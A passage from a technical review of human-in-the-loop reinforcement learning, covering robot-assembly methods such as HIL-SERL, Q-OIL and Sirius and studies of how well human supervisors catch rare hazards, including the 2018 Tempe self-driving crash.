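Scoring also demands a lot of human ability and has fallen out of favour, according to a follow-up paper by Wu and colleagues. The GUIDE experiment partly supports the point about ability. Participants took six short cognitive tests, and those with better results tended to train better agents (p = 0.001). The strength of the link is uncertain, because the paper gives the correlation as 7.522, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Scores on two puzzles about rotating and fitting shapes best predicted success overall, while participants with quicker reactions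 tended to do better in the chase. Even so, agents trained by the average untrained scorer did better in both maze games than agents that learned without a person.

### How much the results reveal about rare situations

Most of these studies report only averages. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both measured success and collisions across all their test scenes together. If one scene in 100 contained an unusual hazard, learning to handle it perfectly would raise an agent's success rate by at most one percentage point, which is less than the roughly four points by which HACO's success rate varied between training runs. Huang and colleagues generated varied scenes to include dangerous and uncommon conditions but give no separate results for them. Zhang and colleagues report only overall scores and success rates for each game.

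Wu and colleagues tested five scenarios separately. Their agent had never encountered a bus or a motorcycle, so the results give some evidence of how it handles unfamiliar traffic. But buses are common on roads, and the researchers did not choose any of the scenarios for being both rare and likely to have serious consequences. The mobile-robot experiments come closest to testing such situations, with separate figures for people who step out, stop or turn without warning. Those experiments compared takeovers only with behaviour cloning, so they do not show whether a well-written reward and a simulator with many staged emergencies would have taught the robots just as well.

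## Robot assembly with human corrections: HIL-SERL

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested takeovers on real robot arms against stronger alternatives than plain behaviour cloning. One alternative imitated a similar number of human corrections, as in HG-DAgger, and another used reinforcement learning with many demonstrations but no corrections. The tasks included pushing a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a part to a car dashboard and threading a belt over two pulleys.

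The system's name, HIL-SERL, stands for Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning. *Science Robotics* published the study in 2025, and several teams have since used HIL-SERL as the baseline to outperform.

### How the training works

An operator first steers the robot through the task about ten times and presses a button when it succeeds. This takes around five minutes and yields about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of everything else. A classifier learns from the camera images to recognise a finished task, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. This way, nobody has to write a formula for, say, how well a card is lined up with its slot. The classifiers were 95 to 99% accurate, and the researchers collected extra examples where the classifiers made mistakes.

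The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer, and the robot starts to practise. The operator watches and can take over at any time with a 3D mouse, a knob that moves the gripper when pushed or twisted. Every step taken during practice goes into a second buffer, and only the operator's steps also go into the demonstration buffer.

Every training batch draws half of its steps from each buffer. The memory-card task took about 32,000 steps of practice. If the demonstration buffer held 2,000 steps by the end, training would use each of them 16 times as often as one of the robot's own steps. The even split keeps the human data from shrinking to a tiny share of each batch, as the falls did in Lipton and colleagues' slope game.

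Each update moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action the current policy would choose there. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high Q. No part of the training tells the policy to copy the operator, so a correction affects it only through the critic. The critic-only method in Wu and colleagues' driving study worked badly on an agent that could already drive. HIL-SERL's policies start untrained, which may be why they avoided this problem.

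Some of the protection against damage comes from ordinary engineering. The policy sends the arm a new target position ten times a second. A separate controller, running a thousand times a second, limits how far the target can be from the arm's actual position, which limits how hard the arm can push. Even random movements are therefore fairly gentle.

The operator takes over often at first, which shows the robot how to solve the task from various states, according to the HIL-SERL project page. Liu et al., who want to automate the operator's work, list three situations that call for help. The robot may hover around one spot with smaller and smaller movements, wrong value estimates may drive it away from its target, or it may be about to hit an obstacle. As the policy improves, takeovers become shorter and rarer, and in Luo and colleagues' training runs the intervention rate eventually reached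 zero.

### Why long rescues mislead the critic

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success. Such takeovers inflate the value estimates, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable.

Suppose the robot presses too hard and tilts the memory card in its gripper. The operator takes over, straightens the card and inserts it 30 steps later. With the discount factor used for this task, γ = 0.97, a success 30 steps away is worth 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40. If the robot could rescue a tilted card only once in 20 attempts, the state would be worth about 0.02 under its own policy.

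The update formula uses the value of the robot's next action, not the operator's. But the data may contain only the operator's actions from that state, all followed by success, and a neural network often assigns similar values to similar actions, including ones absent from the data. The critic may therefore value the tilted state at close to 0.40 and the press that caused it at 0.97 × 0.40, or about 0.39. Training then does little to stop the policy from pressing too hard.

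A short correction inflates the estimates less. If the operator only straightens the card and lets go, the robot has to finish the job, and its failures lower the estimates. The inflation resembles the problem with Li and colleagues' cars, which drove off the road after training with no penalty for takeovers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the inflation in the HIL-SERL critic's estimates in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They took successful episodes that included a takeover, picked out the stretches in which the robot had been going wrong, and compared the critic's estimates with the discounted reward that followed. The estimates were too high on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. The reward included the benefit of the operator's rescue, so the estimates were probably even further above the reward the robot could have obtained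 alone.

### The comparison with imitation

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the belt took six. The imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, ranging from 2% on the belt to 95% on pressing a cable into a clip. In a longer test, the robots had to assemble a whole IKEA shelf using three trained policies in turn. HIL-SERL succeeded in all ten attempts, while imitation succeeded in one out of ten.

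The 49.7% combines results from two imitation methods. For ten tasks, Luo and colleagues used HG-DAgger with the same number of demonstrations and episodes as HIL-SERL, and aimed for a similar number of takeovers. These policies averaged 54.2%. For the other two tasks, where takeovers were impractical, they used behavior cloning on 50 or 200 demonstrations.

HG-DAgger can only copy the operator, including any hesitation or clumsy movement, while HIL-SERL can try other movements and keep those that reach the reward sooner. HIL-SERL's policies took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. The comparison is fair in terms of human effort, but HIL-SERL also learned from the success classifier and thousands of steps of the robot's own practice. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger might reach the same performance with many more corrections and a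 very careful operator.

The researchers also mapped where the gripper went as it learned to insert the memory card. Under HIL-SERL, its positions gradually formed a funnel, wide at the varied starting points and narrow near the slot. When the researchers added small random changes to the robot's actions, Q changed most inside the funnel, so the critic had learned that small errors mattered most there. Under HG-DAgger, the positions were more spread out and the funnel was less distinct. HIL-SERL's robot had practised many slightly wrong approaches and learned to reach the slot from each, which is the kind of experience a robot needs to handle rare states that it causes itself.

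### Where corrections made the difference

The researchers trained three of the tasks again without corrections, once with 200 demonstrations and once with none. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-card insertion | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Dashboard assembly | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

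The middle column is the study's best evidence for live guidance. Those robots had about ten times as many demonstrations as HIL-SERL normally uses, but on two of the three tasks the extra demonstrations did not make up for the missing corrections.

In the dashboard task, two arms must grip a part, lift it together, turn it and line up several pins before they receive any reward. Suppose this takes five stages and an exploring robot has a 20% chance of completing each. It will finish about once in 3,100 episodes, or 17 hours at 20 seconds each. If an operator helps it through the first four stages, it will finish once in five episodes and can start to learn what works.

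The 200 demonstrations did contain a workable solution, since a robot that cloned them succeeded in 35% of trials. HIL-SERL's policy relies on the critic instead of copying demonstrations, and the critic probably gives poor estimates for the many off-course positions that the demonstrations leave out. When an operator takes over in such a position, the correction adds a way back to the data. Inserting the memory card is an easier task of the same kind. The robot has to react to each contact, because slightly too much force tilts the card and too little leaves it outside the slot.

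Flipping depends much less on corrections along the way. The policy controls only two forces and one turning force, and a flip takes about four seconds, so the robot can try many complete flips and soon find out which ones work. Cloning already succeeded in nearly half of trials, whether it used 20 demonstrations or 200. The demonstrations brought the robot close to a good flip, and practice improved the flip from there.

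The researchers used no corrections for Jenga whipping, in which the robot uses a whip to knock one block out of a wooden tower without toppling it. Each attempt lasts two seconds, so the whip would land before an operator could see that a stroke was wrong. The robot started with 30 demonstrations, and a person judged each attempt after it ended. After about 500 attempts, or 1.25 hours of training, it succeeded in all 100 test trials, while a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations succeeded in 8%. Scoring finished attempts was enough because a failed attempt required little more than rebuilding the tower.

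### Forcing the gripper open

Luo and colleagues also disturbed the trained robots. In the dashboard task and the task where two arms pass an object between them, they forced a gripper open after it had picked up an object, and the robot picked the object up again. They pulled a USB plug out of the gripper to imitate a bad grip, and the robot let go and took a better hold, as the robot with the tilted gear needed to. They also moved the motherboard while a memory card was going in and pushed the belt out of shape.

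The results are videos and pictures, with no count of how often the robots recovered, so they show that recovery is possible but not how reliable it is.

The robot could follow the moving motherboard largely because the engineers had it measure its position relative to the gripper's starting point, which changed by a few centimetres between episodes. A shifted starting point produces much the same inputs as a shifted slot, so training had prepared the robot for a part in a new place.

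Luo and colleagues attribute the fresh grips to the robot's own exploration. During training it had sometimes held a part badly, failed to insert it, and then succeeded with a new grip. When a person forces the gripper open, the robot is left in a state that its own mistakes had also produced. Similarly, practice at finding a person it had lost prepared Peng and colleagues' robot for a sharp turn.

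If this explanation is right, live guidance may help with rare situations mainly by bringing the robot to a point where its own exploration earns rewards. The operator may also have shown the robot some fresh grips during takeovers, and the study does not separate what the robot learned from these from what it learned by exploring. One could test this directly by forcing the gripper open on robots trained with and without corrections. This would work best on a task both robots can do, such as memory-card insertion, where the robot trained without corrections still succeeded in almost half of trials.

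Exploration does not prepare the robot for an event that puts it in an entirely new kind of state. A memory-card episode lasts about 50 steps once the robot is good at the task, so 32,000 steps are roughly 640 episodes. If a technician's hand enters the workspace once in 10,000 episodes, the chance of this happening during training is about 6%. Even then, the success classifier would not penalise the robot for touching the hand, as long as the card ended up in its slot.

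### What 100 successes in 100 trials can rule out

A perfect score in a test, like a clean record in training, does not mean a failure rate of zero. After n successes in a row, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the score, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0% for 100 trials and 25.9% for the ten trials with the IKEA shelf. A robot with a 3% failure rate that inserted a memory card every ten seconds would fail about 86 times in an eight-hour shift. The 1,200 successes across all 12 tasks limit the average failure rate to about 0.25%, but any single task could have a higher rate.

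These limits apply only to conditions like those in the tests. For the memory card, the starting position varied by a few centimetres and a few degrees. Luo and colleagues say they did not vary conditions extensively or test the robots in unstructured environments.

A test of this size is even less informative about rare events. Suppose one memory card in 10,000 has a bent edge and the robot always breaks the slot when inserting a bent card. There is a 99% chance that 100 ordinary trials would include no bent cards, and the robot would then score 100%. A robot that handles bent cards perfectly would be only slightly more likely to get that score.

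Engineers can learn much more by staging the event. If they gave the robot 100 bent cards and it handled them all safely, they could conclude that it fails on at most 3% of bent cards. If one card in 10,000 is bent, that would mean at most three such failures per million insertions. The researchers could have got a similar figure from the forced-gripper tests by repeating them 100 times and counting the recoveries.

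### How a reward for success can favour shortcuts

A success classifier judges whether the robot finished the task, regardless of how, and the discount γ makes faster successes worth more. On one IKEA panel, HIL-SERL took 2.7 seconds (27 steps) and the imitation policy took 6.5 seconds (65 steps). With γ = 0.98, a success after 27 steps is worth 0.58 at the start of the episode, and one after 65 steps is worth 0.27. If the faster method broke the panel once in 1,000 attempts, it would still earn about twice as much reward as a slower one that never broke it.

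In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) found that HIL-SERL took a shortcut of this kind. Their robot had to fit a lid into an opening by inserting one edge and then the other, because forcing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL followed the required order in 84% of tests and pushed the lid straight through in the other 16%.

*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a bell-pressing task. The operator corrected the robot whenever it strayed from a safe approach from above. A policy that learned without a model of the operator's preferences still tended to rush to make contact, and it often moved sideways near the bell, which could tip the bell over.

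Corrections reflect the operator's judgement about risk, which the reward leaves out. In HIL-SERL, that judgement influences the policy only as far as it helps the robot succeed sooner or more often. If a risky movement rarely leads to failure, continued practice may teach the robot to ignore the correction. This is a serious weakness when damage is rare but costly, and a reason to let corrections affect the policy directly.

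### Newer ways to weight corrections

Mo and colleagues treat each takeover as a preference for the operator's action over the one the robot proposed. Training moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the robot's, with a strength between 0 and 1 that a network learns for each state. The target for this strength rises when the critic rates the operator's action above the policy's and is 0.5 when it rates them equally. A correction therefore keeps some influence even when the critic rates it no better than the policy's action, whereas Wu and colleagues' imitation term would drop to zero.

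OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of tests on the bell, and HIL-SERL in 98%. The gap was larger for pushing a ball (70% against 36%) and moving a sandbag (68% against 16%). The researchers repeated the sandbag training with cruder takeovers, in which the operator only moved the robot to a safe area. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a method that relied more on imitation fell from 66% to 30%. OHP-RL may therefore suit operators who can recognise danger but cannot do the task well themselves.

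Liu and colleagues correct the inflated values. They train a model on the demonstrations to estimate task progress, and use a drop in estimated progress before a takeover to identify the robot's mistakes. If the critic still assigns a higher value to the robot's action than to the operator's at the takeover, training lowers the value of those mistakes. It also moves the policy towards the operator's action. Average success on five tasks rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with their method, and the intervention rate fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. *ReF-HIL* (2026) addresses the same inflation by learning a separate reference from successful human experience.

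Res-HIL starts from a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and leaves it unchanged. A second network learns a correction to add to each of the cloned policy's actions, partly by copying the difference between the operator's action and the cloned policy's. The method also penalises the last three steps before a takeover, but only for the first two takeovers in an episode. With the published settings, these penalties total at most 0.2 points, while success earns 10. The robot therefore gains little by standing still to avoid takeovers, which is what the cars in the driving studies did.

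Res-HIL scored between 88% and 100% on five tasks. HIL-SERL did almost as well on the two peg-insertion tasks but scored 0% on both versions of a task that required leading a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in. HIL-SERL might have learned the cable task with more time, since Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 45 minutes of training for it and HIL-SERL had needed six hours to learn Luo and colleagues' belt task. Each team also tested its own method, on different robots and tasks, so these comparisons are weak evidence about which of the new methods is best.

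*Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation* (2026) describes a system that uses occasional human takeovers to adjust the reward itself during training. Across six tasks, it needed 28% less human effort, and its performance fell 47.6% less when conditions differed from those in training.

Most of these methods assume that the operator's corrections are reasonably good. *GAINS* (2026) points out that real corrections are often late or inconsistent, and the problem is worse with a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator with a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment takes control of a humanoid's body and hands. Even skilled operators begin a takeover by hesitating, pulling a hand back or adjusting to the robot's posture. ROVE puts a large penalty at the end of this phase so that later success does not raise the value of the earlier mistakes. Its critic also gives more weight to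 better outcomes in the data.

Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the robot improved from 9 to 16 successes in 20 trials at wiping a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 in 30 trials at putting bread in a toaster. A robot trained with HG-DAgger to copy all the operators' corrections became hesitant and did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone.

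## How well people watch and correct: a 2026 robot study and the 2018 Tempe crash

A takeover helps only if the person notices that something is going wrong, steps in soon enough and then acts better than the agent would have. Researchers often test new methods with a computer program in the person's place, because sessions with people are slow and expensive. The program may step in whenever the agent's latest action is poor by some measure, and many methods treat its corrections as close to ideal. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared these two assumptions with what people actually did and found that neither fitted well.

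### When people step in

Eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The tasks involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. Participants watched the arm through two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 time steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

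To score each action, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its value function, V*. The only reward came at the end of a successful attempt, so V* reflects how far a state is from success. If the discount factor γ is 0.97, a state 10 steps from success has a value of about 0.74, and one 40 steps away has a value of about 0.30.

If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions just before takeovers should have scored worse than its other actions. The scores were nearly the same. Progress over the preceding k steps was a better guide:

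progress = V*(now) − V*(k steps ago)

Before takeovers, V* had usually stopped rising or begun to fall. Progress before takeovers was lower than at other times for every participant and task. A single action moves the gripper only slightly, so a person may have little to react to until several poor actions have added up. The original mistake can therefore come well before the takeover, where methods that penalise only the last few steps can miss it.

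Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, the instruction would explain part of the result.

Stalling also predicts takeovers only roughly. The researchers built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to intervene when progress falls below a threshold, and tested it on data they had held back. It caught 61% of the human interventions, but people had intervened in only 17.5% of the cases it flagged. A simulated supervisor that considered only the latest action did worse, at 45% and 11%.

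### How good the corrections were

The person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues also divided the number of steps to success after each action by the number after the best available action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for human demonstrations. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended further from success than it started. Corrections may have been worse than demonstrations because someone who takes over halfway through a task has to adjust to wherever the gripper is.

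These figures may understate people's ability. V* measures how well the reference policy could continue from a given position. Someone who reaches for an object from the left will score badly if the reference policy has learned to grip it from the right, even if both grips work.

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the people and robots had often settled on different strategies, and there is some evidence for this. Both the people and the robots' final policies succeeded in roughly 70 to 80% of attempts, but in the states where people had made corrections, the final policy chose other actions, which scored at least as well as the person's. A supervisor sees only what the robot is doing at the moment and can't tell which solution its policy is moving towards. A robot that copied every correction might mix two good strategies into a bad one, for example by reaching for a point between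 the two grips.

### Corrections as hints, and why they need two critics

Q-OIL, short for Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning, uses corrections as hints about where to explore. For each step under human control, it adds a small bonus b to the usual reward. This slightly raises the estimated value of the person's actions, so the robot tries similar ones more often. The usual reward then reinforces the actions that work, and the robot can still learn to choose others if they don't.

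The bonus could also teach the robot to get into trouble. Suppose success is worth 1, b is 0.1, γ is 0.97 and an operator spends 30 steps freeing a jammed gear. The discounted bonuses add up to about 2.0, twice the reward for finishing the task. A single critic could pass that value back to the action that jammed the gear, which would teach the robot to repeat it.

Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics towards different targets:

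- Task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic critic: r + b · I + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here I is 1 if a person controlled the step and 0 otherwise. Both critics use the task critic's estimate of what comes next, so the bonus applies only to the step that earned it. Each of the operator's moves gains 0.1, and the move that jammed the gear gains nothing. The policy learns from the optimistic critic and from a weak imitation term that pulls it towards the person's actions.

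In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic, success fell as the bonus grew. The second critic probably does not fix the inflated values that long rescues cause in HIL-SERL, because the task critic still learns from episodes that a person rescued.

As takeovers become less frequent, steps with a bonus make up less of the data, so the bonus has less influence on the policy overall. This may not hold in a rare state. If all the data from that state come from one takeover, the bonus continues to favour whatever the person did, and the robot has no experience of its own to compare it with. The bonus could then favour the wrong action, since a large minority of corrections were no better than the robot's own action.

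Teegavarapu and colleagues then asked four people to supervise six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the established methods. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. The simulated supervisor based on progress ranked the methods in the same order as the people did, so it may be a reasonable substitute for people in early tests, even though it predicts individual takeovers poorly.

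One person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained policy that controlled two arms. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation never succeeded. When the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of trials and the other method in 30%, but with ten trials each, that gap could be due to chance.

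The findings about human behaviour come from only eight people, all experienced with robots, and from simulated tasks that began with the arm in the same position each time. The tasks also posed no danger, so a participant who was slow to help a stalled robot wasted only a little training time.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The operator had much the same job as a supervisor in live guidance, who watches a machine that usually copes and steps in when it doesn't. However, the car was not learning from the operator as it drove, so the crash was not a failure of live guidance itself.

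The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
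| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Treats her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking | |
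| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a plan to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time. But the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, because it did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk and discarded its record of where she had been each time it reclassified her.

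Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. In an emergency, the system therefore suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began, and the car travelled about 60 feet in that time. After that, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, so only the operator could brake hard enough to soften the impact.

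The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. One glance, earlier in the trip on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, but this operator had about one second.

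The board named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automatic system poorly, usually because it seldom fails. The more reliable the system, the more likely its operator is to miss a failure. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the system in control.

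The Tempe crash is relevant to how well people can supervise a machine even though the operator was watching television, because other operators had also broken Uber's ban on phones. A more conscientious operator might have stopped the car, but between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 who had broken the ban, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars. Uber's training covered pedestrians who crossed away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. The crossing was therefore not especially rare, but the operator had little reason to expect that the car would fail to handle it.

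### People miss rare things even when they are looking

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published experiments in which people searched for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The effect can be much stronger for very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes about 200 million trials of Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time.

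Experts also miss more targets when those targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic but only 12% when they reviewed the same 100 cases as one set.

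Road hazards show the same pattern. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips that lasted a third of a second. The share of hazards they missed was more than twice as high when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. This seems to happen because people require stronger evidence before they report something they have rarely seen, not because they see less well.

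Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed these experiments using danger ratings from other drivers. Overall, people missed the most dangerous hazards less often than other hazards. But with feedback after each clip, their miss rate for the most dangerous hazards still at least doubled when hazards were rare.

The exact miss rates from such experiments probably don't apply to someone who watches a robot continuously and can see trouble develop. But the direction of the effect is a concern for live guidance, because as an agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes to learn from, as in Pong, and the person watching becomes more likely to miss each one.

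### A stalled robot waits, but a sudden event does not

After noticing a problem, a person still has to take control. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) lists average times from earlier studies of automated cars, ranging from 0.87 seconds to brake to 40 seconds to stabilise the car. Responding to a countdown took 19.8 seconds. The paper also cites a review of 129 studies, which found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't busy with something like a handheld device, and when they received an alert they could hear or feel. A supervisor in live guidance often gets no alert.

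People probably also respond faster when they expect a hazard. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, when a warning came as the hazard appeared, people took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond if every clip contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds if half did. The two figures come from separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

A stalled robot allows for these delays. If it is hovering beside a shaft, it will probably still be there five seconds later, and the person can take over with no harm done. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar contrast between vigilance experiments, in which the signal soon disappears, and medical screening, in which the image stays until the viewer moves on.

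If a technician reaches into the robot's workspace when the gripper is 30 centimetres away and moving at half a metre per second, the gripper will reach the hand in 0.6 seconds. That is less than the fastest average in Pakdamanian and colleagues' list.

Participants in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to wait until progress had stalled before stepping in. That habit would also fail here, because a robot that is about to hit someone's hand may be making excellent progress towards its goal. To prevent the injury, the supervisor has to watch the surroundings as well as the task, and react before anything goes wrong. Live guidance suits many rare states that the robot causes itself, because they often last long enough for someone to help. It is much less dependable for sudden external events, even if a person is present when they happen during training.

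### What could help the person watching

A simulator can run slower than real time, as in the Atari experiments with a human overseer. At a quarter of normal speed, the last 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash would have lasted 4.8 seconds. But the person would wait four times as long between hazards, which could make them less attentive.

Making people take longer over each decision may not be enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, and forcing them to respond more slowly did not help. Those experiments did not test moving scenes, in which slower motion also gives people more time to act. Outside a simulator, the machine itself has to slow down. Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph after the crash, which shortens the braking distance by about 70% if the brakes are applied equally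 hard.

Shorter shifts should help with the decline in attention over time. In a driving simulator, people's ability to react to hazards the automation had missed fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019), a news report on research at two Texas universities. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two hours. Operators could therefore still drive for three times as long as the simulator test before a break.

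People miss rare hazards even in short shifts. Kosovicheva and colleagues' sessions lasted about 30 minutes, and people still missed a much larger share of rare hazards than of common ones. Breaks also create periods when no one is watching, as when the screen was off in Wu and colleagues' driving simulator, unless training stops or someone else takes over.

If two observers each miss 30% of hazards independently, both will miss only 9%. But their misses may not be independent, because they may overlook the same things or each may rely on the other. Having two people search together was another of the seven attempts that did not improve the detection of rare targets.

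Uber had stopped using a second operator about five months before the crash. The NTSB argued that this removed someone who could have spotted the danger and reminded the driver of her duties. It also gave the remaining operator more to do. The argument is sensible, particularly about phones, but the board had no measurements of how much a second person helps. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two operators and added a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The chime can't help a driver who is looking at the road but fails to notice a hazard.

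Kosovicheva and colleagues warned some participants in advance that people tend to miss rare hazards, but this did not help either. The only attempt of the seven that worked added short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether each answer was right. Participants then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

A person supervising a robot could prepare in a similar way, with a few minutes of staged hazards before each session. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the robot pause. But if the training method treats every takeover as proof that the robot made a mistake, the robot will learn to avoid something it was doing well.

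Engineers can also add a safeguard that does not depend on anyone's attention. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on and varied how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation later recreated the situation on a closed track, using the same model of car and a dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

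## Corrections gathered from robots and cars in use

One robot in a laboratory will rarely encounter an event that happens once in 10,000 tasks, but a company with 100 robots, each completing 300 tasks a day, will encounter it about three times a day. If someone takes over at that moment, the recording shows both a failure and a response to it.

Someone has to be watching when the event happens, so the approach makes most sense where people would be supervising anyway. Many partly automated cars have a driver who must step in when necessary, and carmakers can record what the driver does.

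Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, argue that a single robot encounters only a small part of what a fleet encounters. They trained one policy on the pooled experience of 16 two-armed robots, with optional human takeovers. The policy averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The work builds on *SOP* (2026), a system in which robots stream their experience to a central server and receive updated policies. A fleet of this size is still too small to encounter very rare events reliably. If 16 robots each spent five hours on four-minute tasks, they would complete 1,200 episodes and have an 11% chance of encountering an event that occurs once in 10,000 episodes.

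### Sirius: learning on the job

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the idea for robot arms. In the system, called Sirius, a partly trained robot works while a person watches and takes over when the robot gets into difficulty. Together they always finish the task. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on the data recorded so far.

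Sirius uses behaviour cloning, but some steps count for more than others. Training maximises the average of

w(c) · log π(a|s), where w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

Here c is the kind of step, P(c) is its share of the recorded data, and P*(c) is the share the researchers want it to have in training. Corrections always make up half of the training data. The robot's last 15 actions before a takeover get no weight at all, because the operator typically took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already making its mistake. With an invented but plausible mix of data, the weights would be:

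| Kind of step | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Robot acting normally | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Robot just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Human correction | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than the best earlier methods achieved. The share of steps under human control also fell from round to round. Only one operator supervised each task, so the results may partly reflect that person's skill and caution.

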